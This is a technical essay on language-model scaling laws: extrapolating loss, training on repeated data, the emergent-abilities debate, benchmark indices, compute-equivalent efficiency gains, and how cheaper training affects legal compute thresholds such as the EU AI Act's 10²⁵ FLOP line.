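Real estimates are about as uncertain. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of up to 600 million parameters and estimated a floor of 1.35, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 1.6. For this kind of reason, *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes the common practice of reporting a single best curve. Reporting a range of plausible curves would be more honest, but less useful to someone deciding how many processors to buy.

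### Large runs that fail

A curve fitted to completed small runs doesn't show whether a large one will finish. When the AI company Magic tried to scale up a small model in late 2024, the larger runs "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways", according to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Before it could scale up, Magic had to fix bugs, make low-precision arithmetic as reliable as full-precision arithmetic, and find rules for adjusting the settings as models grow. It also found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones.

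Magic now tests each change on three models that span a factor of 100 in compute, and keeps it if the fitted power law suggests a benefit at scale. But a power law with a floor has three constants. If the models are evenly spaced in log compute, it can pass exactly through any three losses that fall by a smaller amount each time, so the fit can't show whether the formula is right. Every few weeks the company also trains a model at a tenth of its full scale, which does test the formula.

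### When the text runs out

Compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year and web text by about 3 percent, according to figures that Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Under the compute-optimal split, training text would have to double every year to keep up with compute. After five years a developer would want 32 times as much text, but the web would have grown by only 16 percent.

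When this will become a problem is uncertain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited an estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Yet Magic lists 33 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent Chinese model, though that count doesn't show how many were new.

The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much repetition is worth. Their largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. They summarized the results by replacing the number of training tokens in the standard formula with an effective number,

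D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and R* a constant that they estimated at about 15.

| Epochs | Equivalent epochs of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 15.7 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training for 60 epochs instead of 16 takes almost four times the compute and adds the equivalent of about five epochs of new data. Repeating the data more than that adds almost nothing. The limit may be higher for other kinds of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same formula to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn by restoring hidden tokens, and finds that diffusion models benefit more from repeated text.

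The formula underestimates the harm from training for too many epochs. In the formula the loss levels off, but in practice it rises, because the model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs but left it out of the formula because they expected that better settings could prevent it.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best achievable loss was about 3.75. They then raised weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero and discourages memorizing, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss then fell steadily with model size, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Combining the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, which the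 standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Part of that gain comes from extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but the standard recipe would still need 3.75 times as much text to match the best combination they trained. The lowest loss achievable with a fixed amount of text therefore depends heavily on the recipe. They expect the gain to persist with more text, but their experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, about a twenty-thousandth of what DeepSeek used.

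Researchers have since tried to find a better formula for repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) aims to predict the best achievable loss from only model size and the amount of unique text, leaving the number of epochs and the settings free. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a memorization penalty that grows with repetition and model size, and finds that strong weight decay cuts this penalty by about 70 percent. Qin and colleagues conclude that Muennighoff's rule of thumb of about four epochs holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters with roughly Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters, and that larger models should repeat text fewer times. Their largest model had 600 million parameters, so that advice is itself an extrapolation.

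Qin and colleagues also found that repeated tokens are worth less when a model has more text per parameter, but Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found the opposite. In their experiments, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after about ten epochs at 300. Qin and colleagues calculated the value of a repeated token from a fitted formula, while Chai and Xiong read it off measured losses. Chai and Xiong point out that where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in a fitted formula becomes a large error in the estimated value of the data. Their method seems more reliable, although the models in these experiments had at most 361 million parameters. About a quarter of Chai and Xiong's comparable repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text, a result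 that Muennighoff's formula can't represent.

For a fixed recipe and half a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong calculate that the loss is lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, more compute raises the loss however the developer splits it between parameters and epochs, at least within the range they studied. Kim and colleagues could keep improving their results with even less text because they changed the settings for each model size. So when text is scarce, the loss for a fixed recipe can start to rise with more compute, and the developer has to change the recipe to benefit from that compute.

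### Whether a long record justifies the next step

Scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude, so it is reasonable to expect them to hold for the next one, but less so for the next several. Kaplan and colleagues' models differed in size by a factor of about two million, or six orders of magnitude. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that n successes in a row will be followed by m more as (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If each tenfold increase counts as one trial, six successes give a chance of 88 percent that the law will hold for the next tenfold increase and 70 percent for the next thousandfold, so even on these generous terms almost a third of thousandfold extrapolations would fail.

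But tenfold increases are not independent trials. The supply of text is finite, and small runs never come close to using it all, so their success is no evidence that there will be enough for a large run.

The record is also less clean than the reply suggests, since it includes Kaplan and colleagues' straight line and the two years of oversized models that followed. Developers have since changed their optimizers, data and tuning rules many times, so the record combines pieces of many curves. It is good evidence that developers tend to find and fix problems, which supports a forecast of continued progress better than it supports extending any particular curve.

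The case for trusting an extended curve is strongest when a developer keeps the training recipe fixed, has plenty of unused training text, and trains models of intermediate size along the way. If a run at a tenth of the final scale matches the curve, only the last factor of ten is untested.

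## From lower loss to greater capability

Researchers have to measure the link between loss and capability separately for each kind of task, and they have found it close for some tasks and weak or missing for others.

### Predicting a score in two steps

The usual method predicts a loss from compute, then a benchmark score from the loss. For the second step, researchers use an S-shaped curve, since a weak model can only guess and a strong one can't score above 100 percent. The curve in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) amounts to

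score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where L is the loss, b the score from guessing, a the distance from there to the top score, L₀ the loss at the middle of the curve and k its steepness. For an invented test with four options per question, let b be 25 percent, a 75 percent, k 10 and L₀ 0.8.

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26% |
| 1.1 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 62% |
| 0.7 | 80% |
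| 0.6 | 91% |

The loss falls by the same amount in every row, but the score rises by about 2 points at the top of the table and 17 in the middle. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss therefore matters little when the loss is near 1.2, but shifts the score by almost 4 points when it is near 0.8. If all of a developer's small models have losses above 1.1, their scores are so close to guessing that the developer can hardly tell at what loss the score will start to rise steeply.

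Bhagia and colleagues based most of their forecasts on the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions, rather than the general pretraining loss. They trained 16 small models with about 1 percent of the compute of two target models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, they predicted both targets' scores to within 2 points, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. When they predicted scores directly from model size and data, without using the loss, the average error was over 30 points.

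They also made the test scores easier to predict by counting as a model's answer whichever option it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. If a model instead sees all the options and has to name a letter, it does no better than chance until it has several billion parameters, so the small models' scores would have been almost useless for prediction.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) applied the method to Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low, although the model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. But Meta also used its older, larger Llama 2 models to fit the S-curve, so the second step required much less extrapolation than the first. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecast performance on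 17 tasks separately and combined the results into a predicted overall score of 0.384. The finished model scored 0.387.

Forecasts from the average loss also assume, as Hu and colleagues spell out, that it contains all the information that matters for every task. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) tested this by comparing the plain average with one that gives more weight to tokens relevant to the task. With the plain average, the typical forecast error was about 15 points on MMLU and 27 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The weighted average reduced these errors to 4 and 8 points. The plain average did slightly better on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, as one might expect, since pretraining loss measures how well a model continues a text.

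### How a smooth fall can look like a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. Suppose also that the loss per answer token halves with each tenfold increase in compute. A loss of ℓ corresponds to a probability of e^(−ℓ) for the correct token, so if errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is e^(−10ℓ).

| Compute | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
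|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 such questions, the two smallest models would almost certainly score zero and the third might get one or two right. The scores would look flat and then rise steeply, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start.

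The longer the answer, the lower the loss must be before accuracy rises. A model gets half of the answers right when its loss per token is 0.69 divided by the number of tokens in the answer. If answers are ten times as long, reaching the same accuracy requires a tenth of the loss, which in this example takes about 2,000 times the compute.

This calculation follows Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who used it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to challenge a claim about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. They acknowledge that errors on successive tokens are not independent, but their formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

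### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3 also failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance on this test with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

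Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed flat. They thought the scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer right.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. A question counts only if the right option gets the highest probability, so that probability can rise for a long time without changing the score. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under either this rule or one requiring an exact match. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump disappeared. When they kept exact matching but used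 many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

This convincingly explains many reported jumps, but the jumps can still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to most people who need it, so a model can suddenly become useful even when its token probabilities improve steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they say they have not ruled out real emergence.

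Some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. On eight tasks, scores rose steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematics problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option.

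Du and colleagues also explained why the threshold had seemed to disappear when Schaeffer and colleagues used a continuous measure called the Brier score. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 percent gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the Brier score improved before the threshold but was still no better than 0.75.

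Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model needs a minimum number of layers to solve, whatever the scoring method. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained from different random starting values sometimes split into two groups, one with an ability and one without. The average over many runs can then rise gradually even though individual models improve abruptly.

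Both sides were partly right, since scoring rules create many apparent jumps but some abilities do stay at chance over a long range of loss. Neither result lets a developer predict where a new threshold will be. Du and colleagues found their threshold only after their models had passed it, and its value, a loss of 2.2, applies to their text and tokenizer.

The amount of compute at which an ability appears also depends on the training recipe. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, even though the PaLM model used less training compute. They suggest better data and a different architecture as possible reasons.

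### How often small models predict large ones

The successful forecasts mostly concern tasks that researchers chose because they were easy to predict. Bhagia and colleagues, for example, left out two benchmarks because the results were too noisy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments. Scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple law, in which the score is a straight-line function of the loss after a suitable transformation. Scores on the other 28 got worse as models improved, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

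That figure probably understates how well the two-step method works. Tasks with an abrupt rise often follow an S-curve, which the method can fit once some models have reached the steep part. The models and tasks also came from a single project. But the result shows that a developer can't assume scores on a new benchmark will be predictable.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate projects, and on three of them the trend differed between the projects. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave a clean curve in one project and an irregular one in the other, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because the models' losses were too close together to reveal it.

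The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two different web collections, and on HellaSwag both followed the same curve when loss was measured on web text. When it was measured on computer code, one collection seemed to give much better scores at the same loss. On another task, changing the text reversed which collection looked better. The models and their scores stayed the same, so the apparent advantage came entirely from the choice of text.

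### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark distinguishes models only over a limited range, since weak models all score near chance and strong ones near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that

score = σ(s × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, s a slope that each benchmark has of its own, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), another S-curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above it scores 88 percent.

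They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores don't matter much as long as enough models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Suppose model X scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and model Z scores 50 percent on a hard one. A third model, Y, scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Y is two units above X and one unit below Z. Z is therefore three units above X, even though X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

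The data don't fix the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does halving them all while doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore chose one benchmark, WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 at exactly 150 and OpenAI's earlier model o3 at about 147 (range 145 to 149).

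These conventions are as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The assumed S-curve matters more, because it determines which differences in capability count as equal. Ho and colleagues compared their scale with the time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Each additional unit of capability corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so their progress is a straight line on the capability scale, while their time horizon multiplies by 7.6 every year. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the scale, and neither scale is the natural one.

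Measured progress also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found signs of faster progress on other measures around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on an index based on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single number also can't represent specialization. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their estimated capability predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They acknowledge that no single number fully captures capability, but defend using one because it is simple.

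### Loss as a measure of capability

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. Accuracy is often noisy and changes in steps, whereas loss is continuous and more stable, as *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) points out. Loss also distinguishes between small models that all score at chance on an exam. It is hard to saturate, since a better model can keep lowering it until it approaches the floor. A developer who keeps the test text secret and unchanged can compare models over many years without replacing the test.

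The main weakness is that the average gives every token the same weight. Suppose 1 percent of the tokens in a test text are the decisive steps of difficult arguments, and a new recipe cuts the loss on those tokens from 1.0 to 0.5. The average falls by only 0.005. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, about 20 percent more compute would lower the average by the same amount, but with the improvement spread over all kinds of tokens. Two models with the same average may therefore differ greatly on the tokens that matter for a particular task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) likewise argues that pretraining loss can stop being informative about a task while measures specific to that task remain informative.

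A given loss value also doesn't correspond to a fixed set of abilities. Nobody can tell from a drop of 0.1 nats whether a model will start to solve a certain kind of problem, and an equal drop later may improve its abilities much more or much less. Post-training can give models with the same loss very different abilities.

Loss is the most reliable guide to capability when the models being compared were trained on the same data. Du and colleagues found that such models had nearly the same scores at the same loss, whatever their size or length of training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that extends this to models with different architectures, settings and tokenizers. If that holds generally, a new optimizer or architecture that lowers the loss on the same data should also improve capability. This is less certain for a recipe that changes the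 training data, because the new data may improve abilities that the test text barely covers, or improve predictions of the test text without helping much with anything else.

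## What an efficiency gain does to the curve

Developers often describe a better training recipe with a single number, such as "three times more efficient". That number comes from a comparison at one level of compute and may not hold for a run a thousand times larger. The gain at the larger scale depends on whether the new recipe's loss curve runs parallel to the old one, falls more steeply or levels off at a lower floor.

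### The gain as a function of compute

Suppose an old recipe reaches some loss with compute C, and a new recipe reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C). Then f(C) is the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain. For example, if the old recipe needs 10²² FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²¹, then f(10²²) = 4. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute because the usual practice of giving each invention one constant hides any dependence on scale.

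The definition works for any measure of performance, but the size of the gain depends on the measure. A recipe with more mathematics in its training text could have a large gain on a mathematics benchmark and a gain below 1 on the loss for news articles. The gains below are for loss on a fixed test text.

### A sideways shift

In the simplest case f is a constant, g. The new recipe then does with compute C what the old one did with g × C. If the old recipe followed L − E = K × C^(−α), where E is the loss floor, the new one follows

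L − E = K × (gC)^(−α) = (K × g^(−α)) × C^(−α).

An efficiency gain changes the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent or the floor. On logarithmic axes, the line moves sideways and keeps its slope.

With Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponent of 0.154, a tenfold efficiency gain cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent at every scale, because 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. Their constants give a total loss of 1.93 for a compute-optimal run with Chinchilla's compute, and the tenfold gain would lower it to 1.86.

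A scaling law still holds after this kind of improvement, but with a new constant. Forecasts made with the old constant are too pessimistic, though a developer can measure the new one with a few small runs and extend the line as before. Returns still diminish, since the next 30 percent cut takes another factor of ten, from either more compute or a better recipe.

Inferring a compute gain from an improvement in loss is risky because the exponents are so small. A 30 percent cut in reducible loss corresponds to a compute gain of about 7 times if the exponent is 0.178, 10 times if it is 0.154, and 46 times if it is 0.093. It is safer to train with both recipes until they reach the same loss and compare the compute they used.

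### A steeper slope

Now suppose the new recipe has a larger exponent. The old reducible loss is K₁ × C^(−k₁), and the new one is K₂ × C^(−k₂), with k₂ greater than k₁. To match an old run that used compute C, the new recipe needs an amount C′ for which

K₂ × C′^(−k₂) = K₁ × C^(−k₁).

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (K₂/K₁)^(1/k₂) × C^(k₁/k₂). The gain is C/C′, so

f(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/k₂) × C^(1 − k₁/k₂).

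If the exponent rises from 0.09 to 0.10, the gain grows as C to the power 1 − 0.09/0.10, or 0.1. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the gain by 10^0.1, or about 1.26, so the gain doubles over a thousandfold increase and quadruples over a millionfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues measured a larger difference, with exponents of 0.067 for an older architecture and 0.093 for a newer one, which would nearly double the gain with every tenfold increase in compute.

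Two such lines cross, and below the crossing point the new recipe is worse. If the exponents are 0.09 for the old recipe and 0.10 for the new one, and the lines cross at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the new recipe would need twice as much compute to match an old run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but only a quarter as much to match one of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who tested the new recipe only on the smallest models would reject it.

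A gain can also grow with scale when neither recipe has been given a better exponent. The change from Kaplan's split of compute to Hoffmann's is an example. Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann's published formula is correct, calculate the loss of a model sized by Kaplan's rule, and work out how much compute the better split would need for that loss. Their formula gives these values:

| Compute of a run with Kaplan's split (FLOP) | Gain from using Hoffmann's split |
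|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

Near 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules recommend almost the same model, so there is almost nothing to gain. In larger runs, Kaplan's rule adds so little text that the shortage eventually dominates the loss. Text grows as C^0.27 under that rule, and its term in the loss falls as text to the power 0.28, so the term falls only as C^(−0.076). That exponent is about half the 0.154 of a run with the right split. Putting both exponents into the formula for f gives a gain that eventually grows as C^0.51, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' approximation for runs above about 10²³ FLOP. The last row of the table extends Hoffmann's formula well beyond the runs it was fitted to, so the direction of the gain there is more reliable than its size.

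### A lower floor

A recipe might instead lower the floor by some amount d and leave the rest of the curve alone. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (1 + d/R)^(1/α),

where R is the old recipe's reducible loss at compute C. In small runs R is much larger than d and the gain is close to 1. As the old recipe approaches its floor, R shrinks toward zero and the gain grows without limit.

The next table compares the three cases, using an invented old recipe with L = 1.80 + 1.20 × C^(−0.09), where C is compute in arbitrary units. One new recipe has a constant efficiency gain of 3, another has an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.09, and the last has a floor of 1.75 instead of 1.80.

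| Compute with the old recipe | Sideways shift | Steeper slope | Lower floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 10³ | 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10⁶ | 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10⁹ | 3 | 7.9 | 14 |
| 10¹² | 3 | 16 | 91 |

Between a thousand and a million units, a developer would struggle to tell the steeper slope from the lower floor, because both gains roughly double. At 10¹² units they differ by almost a factor of six. The difficulty of estimating a floor from small runs therefore affects estimates of efficiency gains as well as forecasts of loss.

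The gain in the last column doesn't exist for losses below 1.80, because the new recipe can reach them with enough compute but the old one never can. Gundlach and colleagues treat this as an edge case in which the function is undefined or, informally, the old recipe would need infinite compute.

If the floor is the true unpredictability of the text, no recipe can lower it. Gundlach and colleagues think it is, and their fits gave a floor close to 1.9 for both a modern and an older design. But the losses of their small models were well above 1.9, so the agreement is weak evidence. A recipe can also have a higher floor of its own, which a better recipe could lower. For example, a model that takes in only the last hundred tokens can't use anything earlier, however many parameters it has, so its loss levels off above the true unpredictability of the text.

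When the supply of text is fixed, the lowest achievable loss depends on the training recipe, as Kim and colleagues showed in experiments with weight decay. If only the better recipe can reach a given loss, the recipes can't be compared by how much compute they need to reach it. It is better to compare how much text each would need.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference recipe. A run with 10²⁴ FLOP and a gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the reference recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. On a plot of loss against effective compute, runs with different recipes all lie on the reference recipe's curve. Effective compute also combines hardware and algorithms in one number. If a developer's physical compute grows fourfold in a year and the gain grows threefold, effective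 compute grows twelvefold.

When the gain f depends on scale, the value to use is f at the reference recipe's compute. In the example with exponents of 0.09 and 0.10, a new run with a million units of compute matches an old run with 4.6 million, so its gain is 4.6. Evaluating f at a million units would give only 4.0.

When gains are constant across scales, changing the reference recipe multiplies every figure by the same number, so the measured rate of progress stays the same. When gains depend on scale, the choice of reference can determine whether there appears to be any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same type of model every year and only increases the compute. The model is a mixture-of-experts transformer, a version of the architecture behind almost all current language models that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Compared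 with an ordinary transformer, its gain is a constant factor of 2, so the measured rate of algorithmic progress is zero. Compared with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, its gain grows by about 63 percent a year, because the advantage over LSTMs increases with scale. An estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore hard to interpret without its reference recipe and level of compute.

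### Cheaper results and better results

A developer can use an efficiency gain to get the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. They adapted both from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which describes the same two effects for methods that need less data.

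In one model, a developer spends an amount of money i, which buys h(i) operations, and the training method turns those operations into a performance of a(h(i)). Cheaper hardware raises h and better algorithms raise a. Either kind of progress improves the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money and lowers the cost of reaching a given performance. Together, they cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

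The access effect spreads capabilities to smaller developers, while the performance effect lets the largest ones move ahead at the same time. Suppose three developers keep their compute constant, all use the newest recipes, and the efficiency gain triples every year. They all seek a result that would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's recipe.

| Developer's training compute (FLOP) | Years until the developer can get the result |
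|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.1 |
| 10²⁴ | 6.3 |
| 10²² | 10.5 |

When the second developer gets there after 6.3 years, the first has a hundred times as much effective compute and may have found capabilities that nobody else can reproduce yet. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large compute investors will tend to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, first and that others will follow.

How much the lead is worth depends on the shape of the curve. With an exponent of 0.154, a developer with a hundred times the compute of its rival always has about half the reducible loss, but the absolute difference shrinks as both improve. On Hoffmann's published curve, runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP differ in loss by 0.11 nats, and after a hundredfold efficiency gain for both developers they differ by only 0.055. If people care about the absolute difference, the smaller developer is catching up. Pilz and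 colleagues give the extreme case of handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters. In tasks where developers compete directly, such as trading, even a tiny lead may be worth a lot.

The assumption that everyone has the same recipes and constant compute is also unrealistic. Large developers have increased their spending faster than others and now keep more of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. That lead ends at once if they publish a model's parameters or someone steals them, because others then don't need to repeat the training.

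### Compute thresholds in law

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures, and efficiency gains change what those limits mean. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has that figure. Other laws set the line ten times higher. These were the main thresholds in early December 2026:

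| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, along with other criteria | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ | Mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

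The EU began enforcement in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The dates for California and New York come from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, those for Illinois from Wilson Sonsini, and the one for South Korea from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In all three American states, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A small company with an unusually efficient training method therefore faces lighter rules even if its model crosses the compute threshold.

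Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls threefold every year, which is at the low end of published estimates. A result that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁵/3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³, three years later. That is less than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. A developer could train a model as good as the ones the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold was meant to catch, using 1/27 of that compute. Even a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than the threshold after a little over two years.

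### Whether cheaper training erodes the thresholds

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that this erosion could eventually make it impossible to control AI through compute. He considers a stricter system than any in the table, in which governments forbid training above a threshold and monitor all large clusters of AI chips. This works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models below the threshold are safe. As algorithms improve, governments have to keep lowering the threshold and find and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks control would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

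A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 317 years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then after a little over five years the same machine could get the same result in one year, provided the model fit in its memory. Barnett is right that lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem of hidden clusters. He therefore expects a lasting system to need restrictions on research as well, and he warns that these may be hard to enforce and to verify across borders.

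The best reply is based on the performance effect. If large compute investors reach each new capability first, a threshold that covers them will cover the first models with a new dangerous capability, even though older capabilities come to need less compute than the threshold. Governments can then test those models and prepare defenses before others catch up. The European Commission similarly describes the EU's threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models at a given time, and accepts that the set of models may change.

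This is a good argument for thresholds that trigger testing and disclosure, which is mostly what the current laws require. It is a much weaker argument for a ban, because a capability too dangerous for the leader to have is no safer when a smaller developer acquires it later. Pilz and colleagues claim only that oversight of large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", and they advise governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available. They also note that some specialized models never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

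Higher spending on training has the opposite effect on a fixed threshold, because more models cross it, including some that are no longer among the best. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this as the reason for the law's annual review. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to identify frontier models should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs.

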